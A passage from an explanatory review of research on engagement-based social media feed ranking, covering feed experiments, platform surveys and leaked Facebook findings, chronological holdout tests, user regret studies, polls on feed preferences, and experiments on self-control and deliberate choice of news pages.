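| Guess and colleagues | Default feed to chronological, Facebook and Instagram | Time and activity fell substantially | No significant change in polarization | Not a headline outcome |
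| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile political posts, X | Little or no decline, depending on the version | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | Less anger and sadness during sessions; no significant change in calm or excitement |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological feed to For You, X | +0.14 SD | Policy opinions 0.12 SD more conservative; no significant change in polarization | No significant change in well-being |
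| Brady's team, as told by Northwestern University | Engagement feed compared with alternatives, Bluesky | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | Network seemed more hostile to the other party | Less enjoyment than with the diversified feed after the election |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative feeds, Facebook, X and Reddit | Time up on X, down on Facebook and Reddit | Polarization −0.027 SD | −0.038 SD |
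| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts hidden, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube | −0.054 SD | Not a headline outcome | Mixed, in a separate survey experiment |

Only Guess and colleagues, Gauthier and colleagues, and Brady's team compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological one, the relevant baseline for proxy divergence. Their headline results don't show whether users wanted the posts in one feed more than those in the other. The other three experiments changed the content of existing feeds, so they can show that a certain kind of post makes people angry or keeps them on the site, but not how much of that content engagement ranking adds.

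### What happens when everyone's feed changes

Each experiment changed the feeds of a small fraction of a platform's users. Writers had no reason to change their posts, because almost all of their readers still had the usual feed. The experiments therefore didn't measure how writers would respond if a platform demoted angry posts for everyone. Angry posts would then gain them fewer readers, and some would change their style.

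Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. The ranking rewards certain messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of content gradually changes for everyone. Weak or inconsistent effects on individual readers' opinions are therefore compatible with larger effects on the whole platform. As a commentary on misinformation, the article argues for measuring these effects but does not estimate their size.

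As in the Twitter audit, a chronological baseline can hide part of this effect. Suppose that 10% of posts on a platform were angry before it adopted engagement ranking, and that the share rose to 20% over several years as writers learned what spreads. If 26% of the posts in the engagement feed are now angry, an experiment comparing it with the chronological feed will show a difference of 6 percentage points, although the total effect of engagement ranking is 16 points. Platforms' own long-running chronological test groups have the same limitation, because their members read posts written for the engagement feed that everyone else sees.

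Gauthier and colleagues showed that readers' choices also change the chronological baseline. People they moved to the For You feed started following more conservative political activists. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. In the Twitter audit, this influence was only likely, but here a few weeks of exposure caused a measurable change. People kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm, which may also explain why switching it off had so little effect on opinions.

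Readers are also writers, which could amplify the effect of a change. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts by other people and found that participants' own posts became less toxic. If everyone wrote less toxic posts, everyone would see fewer of them, and so on. Suppose that a change directly reduces the toxicity people see by d, and that each reduction in what they see leads to a reduction r times as large in what they write. The total effect is

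d + rd + r²d + … = d / (1 − r)

If the direct effect were 10% and r were 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the total effect would be about 14%. An experiment that changes only a few people's feeds would measure only the 10% direct effect.

The strength of this feedback is uncertain. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking showed participants more moral and emotional political posts that favoured their own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such things, and those overestimates were associated with a greater intention to do the same. On Bluesky, people with the engagement feed underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, but their own posting didn't change significantly over eight weeks. People may not act on intentions they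 form on a simulated platform when they have a real audience.

Most users post little. Politicians, journalists and full-time creators have more to gain from studying what spreads, and they supply many of the posts that other people see. Stray and colleagues suggest that these groups' incentives could matter even more than feedback among ordinary users. They expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did, though their design couldn't test this. A platform could test it better by changing the feeds of whole countries or language communities, so that writers and their readers were in the same group.

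Such a test might also turn up unwelcome surprises about users' experience. Stray and colleagues had planned to promote posts that a classifier rated as nuanced, but dropped the plan after finding that the classifier mostly detected longer comments. If a platform had ranked everyone's feed by that score, writers would soon have learned to pad their posts. An experiment with 1,300 readers wouldn't have exposed this problem, because too few people would have seen the altered feed for any writer to notice.

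## What platforms' own surveys and experiments found

Platforms survey users about individual posts, and they can keep a group of users on a different feed for months or years and compare them with everyone else. Only part of this research is public. In the public results, users often engage with posts they later say they dislike, but they also spend less time on a platform and return less often when it stops ranking by engagement.

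### From survey answers to a ranking score

In an item-level survey, a platform asks a user about one particular post or video. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) describes asking people whether they preferred a certain viral post to another post, and reports that the company surveyed tens of thousands of people a day. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) reports that Facebook was also asking people which posts were worth their time.

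Nobody can answer questions about every post, so the platform trains a model on the answers it has. The model uses information about the post, the user and past engagement to estimate the chance that this user would answer favourably. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, this is no different in principle from predicting a like. The platform can then add the prediction to the ranking score:

S = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ + wₛpₛ

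where pₛ is the predicted chance that the user would call the post worth their time, and wₛ is the weight the platform gives to that answer.

In the first section's invented example, the friend's holiday photo scored 0.1675 and the provocative remark about parking scored 0.285 under Twitter's 2023 weights. If the user has a 70% chance of calling the photo worth their time and a 40% chance of saying so about the remark, a survey weight wₛ of 0.5 raises the totals to 0.5175 and 0.485, which puts the photo first. If wₛ is 0.2, the totals are 0.3075 and 0.365, and the remark stays first. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses surveys in ranking even if engagement still decides most of the order.

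Besides asking the right question, a survey can go to a random sample of users, whereas a small fraction of users produce most of the likes and comments on a typical platform. Surveys are also harder for organized groups to game.

Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a daylong workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven major platforms. Five of those platforms already used item-level surveys. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes survey use in recommendation as "far from pervasive," so the workshop probably drew companies unusually interested in surveys.

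One platform at the workshop reported that the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically about 0.2. If both follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation would pick the better-rated of two random posts about 56% of the time. As the first section showed, a correlation this weak can still help a platform choose a few posts from hundreds.

The 0.2 measures how well a model can predict people's answers from all the data a platform has, including engagement. It is not the correlation between engagement and what users say they want. A low figure could mean that engagement is a poor guide to those answers, or just that the answers depend on moods and circumstances that no platform can observe. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some subjects than for others.

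### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the publicly available numbers concern Facebook, and many come from the Facebook Papers, more than 1,300 internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues published some of them in batches in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, after outside experts had reviewed and redacted them. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) describes another collection, FBarchive, which Harvard researchers built. Cunningham and colleagues cite FBarchive for many of their numbers.

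Haugen worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, so the documents she saw and chose to copy probably over-represent research on harm. Many of the documents are notes employees wrote for colleagues. The published summaries often give a single percentage with no sample size or margin of error, and nobody outside the company can rerun the analysis. Company announcements have the opposite bias, because a platform has little reason to publicize a test that makes its feed look bad.

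The workshop partly made up for this, since people from rival platforms could compare what they had seen. But Cunningham and colleagues usually don't name the platforms behind a claim. They also believe platforms should use item-level surveys more, so the results they report in favour of engagement ranking deserve particular attention.

Further documents have come out through Congress and the courts. In 2023, Senator Blumenthal's office released material on the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, an Instagram survey programme that asked users about experiences such as unwanted sexual advances. Such surveys can show how common a bad experience is, but they provide little evidence about whether engagement is a good proxy for what users want unless the company also records which posts were involved and how users reacted to them.

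### Posts that people engage with but dislike

On a press call in November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that people tend to engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules (Facebook, 2018). This seemed to be true wherever Facebook drew the line, so stricter rules would only have moved the point where engagement peaked. In a note published the same day, he added that people engage more with such content "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content."

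Zuckerberg had access to both the engagement data and the surveys, and he was describing a problem with his own product. But he was also announcing a plan to reduce the distribution of such content, and he described an average without saying how many people disliked the posts or how strongly. Social Media Today reports that Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, has made a similar point about the "car crash we can't look away from."

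Facebook said in 2015 that viral hoaxes could attract many comments and reshares, which it would normally treat as signs of an interesting story, but that people reported wanting to see hoaxes less than other posts. It began ranking viral posts lower in the feed if a significant number of people surveyed preferred other posts.

Facebook later asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world." In 2020 its researchers found that posts seen by very many people were more likely than average to be rated bad for the world and less likely to be rated good. The pattern was strongest in the most widely seen 1–2% of posts. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported the finding in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* before Haugen's leak, so it doesn't depend on which documents she chose to leak.

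This is the closest the public record comes to comparing users' judgments at different levels of engagement. It also fits Goodhart's concern about the posts that score highest on a proxy. But a post can have wide reach without high engagement, as when a celebrity's dull post reaches millions of followers. A post that spreads widely also reaches people far from its original audience, who may judge it more harshly than the author's friends would.

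The question is a further problem, because someone can enjoy a piece of celebrity gossip and still call it bad for the world.

Facebook's engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed. According to Roose and colleagues, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. The team tried a second version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in the feed than the first version had but did not reduce visits, and Facebook approved it.

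The company chose this version partly for its effect on engagement, even though it fit less well with what users said was good for the world. A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never makes a News Feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent. Roose and colleagues' account is compatible with that, since the approved version still demoted some posts that users considered bad for the world.

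Another test used a question closer to what people want for themselves. Facebook collected what it called "lightweight negative feedback," such as a tap on the X in the corner of a post. It used this to train a model called p(dislike), the predicted probability that a user would dislike a post, and included the prediction in the ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report these differences from the control group:

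| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Post was "worth your time" | +3.3% |
| Post helps to understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Post leads to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of viral inflammatory content | −8% to −10% |

If the changes are relative, a platform where users had called 60% of posts worth their time would have reached about 62%. The gain is modest, but it came from a signal few people give. Facebook found that users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

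The p(dislike) test is good evidence that engagement ranking had left room for improvement. But Facebook ranked both groups' feeds largely by engagement, so the test can't show whether either feed was better than a chronological one.

### How strong is the conflict between engagement and quality?

Many workshop participants reported that posts with high predicted engagement tend to score lower for quality, which platforms measure with paid raters or with classifiers for problems such as clickbait and spam. Several thought this tendency was stronger for political and health posts. This matches Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit, in which engagement ranking did worse than the chronological feed only for political posts.

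Engagement and quality can appear to conflict among the posts that users see, even if the two are unrelated among all the candidates. Suppose a platform shows a post only if its engagement and quality scores add up to at least 10. A post with a quality score of 2 then needs an engagement score of at least 8, while a post with a quality score of 8 needs only 2, so the low-quality posts that users see will tend to have high engagement. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this problem, but say the participants still felt they had enough evidence of a real conflict.

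Facebook acted on this evidence in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. In an earlier 15-day test, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts had reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

### What happens when platforms turn the ranking off

The evidence in favour of engagement ranking comes from users whom platforms moved to chronological or nearly chronological feeds. Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, concludes that such users consistently spend less time on the platform and are less likely to keep coming back. The workshop paper gives four public results:

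| Platform and period | Change with a chronological or nearly chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent 3% lower after 10 days and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent 20% lower on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent 10% lower on average over three months |
| Twitter, group that began in 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

The first row probably refers to a test that Kantrowitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher shut off nearly all ranking for 0.05% of users. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), users had a worse experience, but Facebook made more money. The company therefore had a reason other than short-term revenue to keep ranking.

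Retention is better evidence of value than time spent, but people may also return out of habit or because their friends make plans on Facebook.

The chronological feeds in these tests also had fewer filters against spam, clickbait and abuse than the normal feeds, so some of the benefit attributed to engagement ranking comes from those filters. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed contained 70% more untrustworthy content on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram. Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. A chronological feed with the same filters as the normal feed might have lost fewer users.

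Years of ranking may also have made the chronological feed worse. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a 2018 presentation in which an employee asked, "Is Ranking Good?" The employee agreed that use drops immediately when Facebook turns ranking off, but argued that ranking had changed what it means to add a friend. Adding people who don't interest the user has almost no downside, the employee reasoned, because the algorithm hides their posts.

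Suppose someone has 100 real friends on Facebook and has added 300 acquaintances whom the ranking mostly hides. If everyone posts equally often, three-quarters of a chronological feed will come from acquaintances. The user will probably find it dull, but might have been happier with a chronological feed all along if they had kept a shorter friend list. Other employees disagreed with the presentation in their comments, and it was more an argument than a measurement. Still, this effect is a plausible reason why these tests could overstate the benefits of engagement ranking.

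Leaving the ranked feed on is also weak evidence that people approve of it, because defaults strongly affect which settings people use. Research at Twitter found that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. An internal Meta document from 2021, which Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit, reports that only 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the option on, whereas 35% left them hidden when Meta had turned it on for them.

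### The 2018 change that raised satisfaction slightly

In January 2018, Facebook began ranking by what it called "meaningful social interactions," prioritizing posts likely to start exchanges between people. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with the new ranking than in a holdout group kept on the old one. If this is a relative change and, for example, 20% of the holdout group gave the top answer, the share with the new ranking would be 20.1%.

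Other surveys showed even smaller effects. Facebook asked 100,000 people about their general well-being and found no difference between them and a group that had kept the old ranking for six months. Results for satisfaction with the feed and its relevance were insignificant or barely significant. Workshop participants agreed that such broad measures rarely change enough for a platform to detect, so a weak result doesn't mean that users were indifferent to the posts they saw.

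The 0.5% gain is weak evidence that engagement is a good proxy for what users want, because the old feed also ranked posts largely by engagement. Facebook was comparing two mixes of reactions, and the small gain may have come from choosing reactions that matter more to people.

Meanwhile, employees were finding that the change had made posts on Facebook angrier. Company researchers said publishers and political parties were rewriting their posts to provoke outrage because it drew the comments and reactions that the new ranking rewarded, the Wall Street Journal (2021) reported. A team of data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content," including politics and news.

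Both findings can be true because the holdout group, which kept the old ranking, also read posts that publishers had written for the new one. If the new ranking raised satisfaction by 1 point for any given set of posts, but the angrier posts lowered it by 2 points for all users, the holdout test would show a gain of 1 point even though everyone was less satisfied than before. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the change in posts affected all users, so it is unclear whether the losses were larger than the gains.

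### Results that reversed over time

A launch test of a week or two can mislead a platform. Cunningham and colleagues report three cases in which the early and later results differed:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook gave a group of users fewer quality filters | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above that of a holdout group after three months |
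| YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks (2012) | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |

The filters with the largest effect on Facebook were those against clickbait and pages full of ads. People click on tempting headlines at first, and may be disappointed many times before they decide the feed isn't worth opening. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users know from the start how strongly a feed tempts them to keep scrolling. These results suggest that real users can take months to find out, and that a worse feed looks better in the company's data until they do.

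Ranking videos by clicks rewards misleading titles, even if viewers leave after ten seconds. YouTube first fixed this by adding watch time to its ranking, but watch time is also an engagement proxy and can reward a video for being long or hard to stop watching. YouTube later asked viewers what they thought of particular videos and trained a model to predict everyone else's answers. It now uses those predictions in ranking.

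In all three cases, immediate engagement was a poor guide even to later use of the platform. A company could find this out by running longer tests, without asking users anything. A group of people who had worked on and studied large platforms also argue in Lawfare that companies that want to last have to consider more than engagement.

The sample is small, though, and not random. The two-year result comes from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and the "trashy" result comes from a YouTube executive's account in a book by the investor John Doerr. Executives like to tell stories in which a company does the right thing and then profits from it, so the public would be less likely to hear about cases in which a quality filter permanently drove users away.

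Waiting longer doesn't always favour the less engaging feed. Platforms reported that the losses from switching to chronological feeds persisted for months or years. Facebook used early tests to judge its stronger demotion of posts that were "bad for the world." Visits might have recovered after three months, as watch time did on YouTube, or kept falling.

### Inferring value from a "See less often" button

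Surveys reach few people, so inferring from behaviour which items users valued would help platforms. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried this at Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no quantity and estimated the chance that a user valued an item, given everything the user did with it.

The method requires the researchers to assume what one action, called the anchor, means. They chose the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody presses it for an item they value. Likes would have been a worse choice, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. The researchers used three days of data on notifications that Twitter's algorithm had selected, such as a message that several people had liked a tweet, and did not study the feed itself.

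A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the anchor helps interpret other actions. It has 1,000 of these notifications and assumes, as the researchers did, that users valued half of them.

1. Users click on 100 of the 1,000, or 10%, but on only 7% of notifications that Twitter sends at random. The researchers assumed that random notifications have no value, so 7% is the click rate for unvalued ones. The 500 unvalued notifications therefore got 35 of the clicks, and the valued ones got 65.
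2. Users press "See less often" on 7 of the 100 they clicked. All 7 must be among the 35 unvalued ones, so people press the button for 20% of the notifications that they click but don't value.
3. Among clicked notifications that led to a reply, users press the button only 1.4% of the time. Since 1.4 is 7% of 20, about 7% of these notifications were unvalued and 93% were valued.

These numbers roughly match two of the real estimates, 0.65 for a click and 0.93 for a reply. The estimate was 0.84 for following a link, 0.95 for lingering more than 12 seconds, and 0 for turning notifications off. A platform could rank by the combined estimate instead of choosing a weight for each action by hand.

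Each step depends on an assumption that could fail in just the cases that matter. Milli, Belli and Hardt acknowledge that if Twitter's algorithm had learned to pick notifications that people click without valuing them, step 1 would count the extra clicks as value. Step 3 assumes that people who reply to something they don't value are as likely to press "See less often" as people who merely click on it. Someone busy arguing may never press the button, and the method would then treat the angry reply as a sign of value.

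That could be why replies did so well here, even though Epstein and colleagues found that the posts people reply to on X have little to do with their values. This study also looked at notifications, while theirs looked at the feed. A notification that an old friend has tweeted for the first time in months invites a friendlier reply than a stranger's provocation.

The estimates also depended heavily on the model's structure. In the simplest version, which treated all actions as unrelated once value was known, the estimate for a click was 0. A second version accounted for people having to open a tweet before replying to it, and the estimate rose to 0.32. The researchers then realized that people often click on a notification to see what it is before pressing "See less often," which had made clicks look like a sign of dislike. Accounting for this raised the estimate to 0.65.

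The researchers preferred the last version because, as they expected, a retweet counted for more than a reply and a reply for more than a click. That is a reasonable check, but since they used those expectations to choose the model, its results can't also be evidence that the expectations are right. They suggest comparing the estimates with users' survey answers about what they value, which would be a much stronger test, but they did not do this.

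## Regret, self-control and deliberate choice

Someone annoyed after using social media may wish they had seen different posts, stopped an hour earlier or never opened an account. Only the first wish is direct evidence about engagement ranking, because it concerns the posts the ranking selected. People can also waste an hour on a reverse-chronological feed or feel unable to leave a platform that uses one. Most research on regret and self-control is about time spent or membership, so it is weaker evidence about the proxy than it may seem.

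### Which phone sessions people regret

*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the phone use of 17 American Android users for a week in the summer of 2024. A research app sampled periods of phone use. Whenever a participant opened an app during one of these periods, the research app asked why, offering answers such as communicating with others, browsing social media or "no specific goal." It then took a screenshot every five seconds. At 8 p.m. participants looked back at the day's screenshots and, for each visit to an app, rated their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

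The researchers looked more closely at 664 visits to Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit, which produced 34,313 screenshots over about 50 hours. GPT-4o described each screenshot and then assigned it to one of seven activities, including messaging, searching, reading comments, viewing posts from followed accounts and viewing recommended posts from other accounts. In a test, the model's labels matched those agreed by two human coders about 79% of the time. The researchers left out X because its "For You" and "Following" feeds often look identical in a screenshot.

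Participants regretted visits spent mainly on recommended posts more than visits spent mainly on posts from accounts they followed. They regretted reading comments and viewing recommended posts about equally, and messaging and searching least.

Visit length could explain part of this pattern. On Instagram, participants tended to start with messages and followed accounts, then see more recommended posts after about a minute. Longer visits would therefore contain a larger share of recommended posts, and people may regret those visits simply for being long. But visits with a larger share of recommended posts were still more regrettable after Guo and colleagues controlled for duration, the app and the person's reason for opening it. Labeling errors probably don't explain the difference either, since mixing up the two kinds of post would usually make them look more alike.

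People's intentions also mattered:

| Why the participant opened the app | Visits | Average regret | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| To communicate, and did only that | 46 | 2.87 | 3 |
| To communicate, but also did other things | 90 | 3.02 | 3 |
| To browse social media | 181 | 3.95 | 5 |

Guo and colleagues argue that apps steer people away from activities they value. When people opened an app to communicate, only 37% of the screenshots showed messaging, and about 48% showed feeds, shared posts or comments. Yet getting sidetracked raised average regret by only 0.15 points on the seven-point scale. People felt more regret when they set out to browse and did so, and the most when they opened an app for no particular reason.

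This study comes closer to testing engagement ranking than most research on regret, but its ratings cover whole visits rather than individual posts. One participant regretted browsing Facebook to avoid other tasks more than browsing it as a planned break, though the posts could have been equally good both times.

The comparison between recommended and followed accounts suggests that people get less from strangers' posts than from posts by accounts they chose. It can't show whether ordering posts by predicted engagement makes a feed worse than a chronological one, because Facebook and Instagram rank posts from followed accounts too. The sample was also tiny, and reviewing their phone use every evening may have made participants more inclined to regret it.

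### YouTube videos that volunteers reported

Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, had earlier collected regrets about individual videos on a much larger scale. For its *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers used a browser extension that let them report videos they regretted. They reported 3,362 videos between July 2020 and May 2021.

YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos, but by its own account recommendations drive about 70% of viewing time, so that share alone is weak evidence that recommendations lead to more regret. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. The rate for recommendations was about 45% higher, though the difference was only around four videos in 10,000. Reporting a video takes effort, so volunteers probably left most regrets unreported, and those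 may follow a different pattern.

The volunteers had joined a project run by Mozilla, which had campaigned over YouTube's recommendations since 2019, so they were not typical viewers. They may have been more willing to report a recommended video than one they had looked for themselves. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Many reports concerned misinformation, violence or hate speech, so some volunteers may have meant that nobody should see the video, rather than that they wished they had spent the time differently.

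Other reports look more like ordinary recommendation failures. One volunteer mostly watched videos about wilderness survival but kept getting recommendations for far-right channels. Where Mozilla knew what a volunteer had watched beforehand, 43% of the regretted recommendations were unrelated to it. This figure would be more useful with the same figure for unreported recommendations, since viewers can also welcome unrelated videos.

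The reported videos had gained a median of 5,794 views a day, compared with 3,312 for other videos the volunteers had watched. Similarly, Facebook found that users were more likely to rate the most widely seen posts as bad for the world. Neither result shows that engagement ranking gave people less of what they wanted than a chronological feed would have. Mozilla's baseline was search, where viewers state what they want before YouTube selects anything.

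In 2022, Mozilla tested whether people could improve their recommendations by giving YouTube feedback. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes a project with 22,722 participants and about 568 million videos, which included a randomized experiment. Engadget reports how many unwanted recommendations each control prevented:

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
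| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

A YouTube viewer who would otherwise have received 100 unwanted recommendations would still get about 88 after using the dislike button. Clicking "Not interested" also had little effect, even though it is about as clear a stated preference as a platform can collect without a survey.

The experiment weakens the argument that people who dislike their recommendations can easily correct them. A deliberate signal, like the one in Shirali's model, can help users only if the platform gives it enough weight. But the experiment doesn't show that optimizing for engagement caused the unwanted recommendations. YouTube might have treated a dislike as applying only to one video when the viewer meant to reject the whole subject.

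### What people say feeds should show

In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, the psychologist Steve Rathje and colleagues asked 511 Americans, matched to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, what goes viral on social media and what should. Respondents thought that divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to spread widely but shouldn't do so. They thought accurate, nuanced and educational content should spread widely but usually didn't. These views varied little with political orientation.

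The agreement is impressive, but the question was about what should spread across a whole platform. Someone might enjoy arguments about football but think platforms shouldn't promote arguments to everyone. People can also agree that divisive content is bad without agreeing on which posts are divisive. In the Twitter audit, users wanted to see many of the posts that attacked their political opponents. Rathje and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that people disapprove of what they think platforms amplify, but weaker evidence that they would reject those posts in their own feeds.

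YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm to chronological feeds* (2026) reports a more recent poll, in which 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users of social media, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones.

The difference has several possible explanations. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian news article about the poll, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. It also reports that preferences were strongly related to age, so part of the difference may be that heavy users are younger. Or liking algorithmic feeds may lead people to use social media more, as someone who trusts revealed preferences would expect.

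How strongly the public prefers chronological feeds also depends on how much weight heavy users get. If the heaviest users are a fifth of the public but account for three-fifths of the time spent on social media, everyone else would prefer chronological feeds by 48% to 21.5%. Chronological feeds lead by 20 percentage points when each person counts equally, but by only 7 points (42% to 35%) when people are weighted by time spent. Engagement data also give heavy users more weight.

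People who prefer one kind of feed can still approve of the other. YouGov's earlier survey, *Social Media Preferences*, found that 76% of respondents said it would be good for a platform to have chronological display, and 48% said the same of algorithmic display. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have approved of both.

Unlike Mozilla's study, the 2026 poll compares algorithmic feeds with a chronological feed, the usual baseline for proxy divergence. But respondents judged the idea of each feed, not the posts they would have seen. In the Twitter audit, people rated the posts in their engagement feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed. Both answers could be sincere, since people may value a chronological feed for being predictable and letting them control which accounts appear in it. Ratings of separate posts would miss those benefits.

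### Limits that people set on themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied choices that had consequences for the people making them, unlike telling a pollster that you prefer a chronological feed. In the spring and summer of 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that tracked their smartphone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

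Some participants, chosen at random, could set themselves daily app time limits that took effect the next day. People who expect to use an app tomorrow only as long as they want have no reason to set a limit today, so those who do set one probably expect to be tempted. Participants who could set limits used the apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than those who couldn't, even though nobody paid them to set any.

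Separately, the researchers paid some participants the equivalent of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. In the three weeks after the payments ended, these people still used the apps about 19 minutes a day less than the others. This suggests that social media use is partly a habit, so using it less now makes it easier to use it less later.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then used a model of habits and temptation to estimate how much people would use these apps if they had no self-control problems. They concluded that such problems caused 31% of social media use, compared with the 16% reduction from self-imposed limits. The estimate can exceed the observed reduction because many participants could postpone a limit when they reached it, and because people may underestimate how tempted they will be. However, the 31% depends on the model, whereas the 16% was measured by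 comparing randomly assigned groups.

The experiment is strong evidence that time spent overstates what people want, as in the model with an impulsive and a reflective self. But it didn't change which posts appeared first. A limit on Instagram blocks messages from friends along with recommended videos, and web browsers don't have a ranked feed. People might have set similar limits if every feed had been chronological.

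In one of the platforms' own experiments, in 2020, Facebook users spent 20% less time on the platform when their feed was chronological. If 31% of use comes from self-control problems, some of the lost time may have been time users didn't want to spend. But the 31% is an average across all use, and users may want the minutes that engagement ranking adds more or less than the average minute. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to ranked or chronological feeds and letting both groups set limits on their use. If the ranked group chose tighter limits relative to their actual use, the ranking would probably be adding time they didn't want.

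### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Even someone with perfect self-control might use a platform they wish didn't exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a 2023 working paper. With real money at stake, they asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They also asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for other students at their university to deactivate along with them.

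On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to leave alone but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. Instagram users wanted $47 to leave alone and would have paid $10 for everyone to leave. If being without TikTok along with everyone else is worth $0 to a user, the average TikTok answers imply these values:

| Situation | Value to the user |
|---|---|
| Nobody at the university uses TikTok | $0 |
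| Everyone uses TikTok, including this user | −$28 |
| Everyone else uses TikTok, but this user has left | −$87 |

The user is $59 better off staying on TikTok than being the only one to leave, so staying is a sensible choice. A company that sees the user return every day can infer that they prefer membership to being left out, but not that TikTok benefits them. The averages also hide differences between users. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that TikTok's existence makes 64% of its active users in the sample worse off, compared with 48% for Instagram.

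These figures come from students, who may worry more than older users about missing what their friends are talking about. Someone might also pay for everyone to leave because they think TikTok is bad for other people. But the central result can hold even if users aren't mistaken about their own interests.

The experiment concerns participation in the platform, not how it ranks posts. A chronological Instagram could create the same trap if everyone's friends used it, and the students didn't say which posts they would rather see. The result still weakens the case for measuring value by retention, since people may keep returning to a disappointing feed if leaving would cut them off from their friends.

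### Choosing news pages deliberately

People may also follow accounts without much thought. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) ran a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users in early 2025 to see what would happen if they chose deliberately. The researchers first recorded which news pages each person followed. They then asked for the person's ideal combination of political slant and reliability, and compared it with the average for those pages. They measured reliability using 0-to-100 ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news outlets' journalistic standards.

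On average, participants followed pages that were more partisan and less reliable than they said they wanted. The average gap in slant was roughly that between MSNBC and the *New York Times*. The average gap in reliability was about 15 points, roughly that between the *Huffington Post* and the *New York Times*.

Many participants had followed these pages without seeking them out. Only 28% said they typically found a page by searching for it, while the others typically followed one because someone had shared its content or Facebook had recommended it. 70% said they couldn't remember the last news page they had followed. Of those who said they could, only 8% named the right one.

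About a week later, the researchers showed some participants a list of 12 news outlets they didn't follow and up to 12 that they did, with a button to follow or unfollow each one. Other groups saw the same kind of list with information about slant or reliability. Another group received the reliability information without the list and buttons, and a control group received nothing.

Of the participants given the list without any new information, 71% followed or unfollowed at least one page. They added an average of 1.90 pages by the end of the experiment, while people who received only the reliability information added 0.09. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that most people hadn't carefully optimized the set of pages they followed. If they had, a reminder to choose should have changed little, and useful new information should have changed more.

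The choices brought people closer to the ideals they had described earlier. Participants who saw the list without extra information achieved about 56% of the improvement in slant that was possible with the same number of changes. Average reliability rose clearly only when the list included reliability ratings, probably because people had a poor idea of how reliable their pages were.

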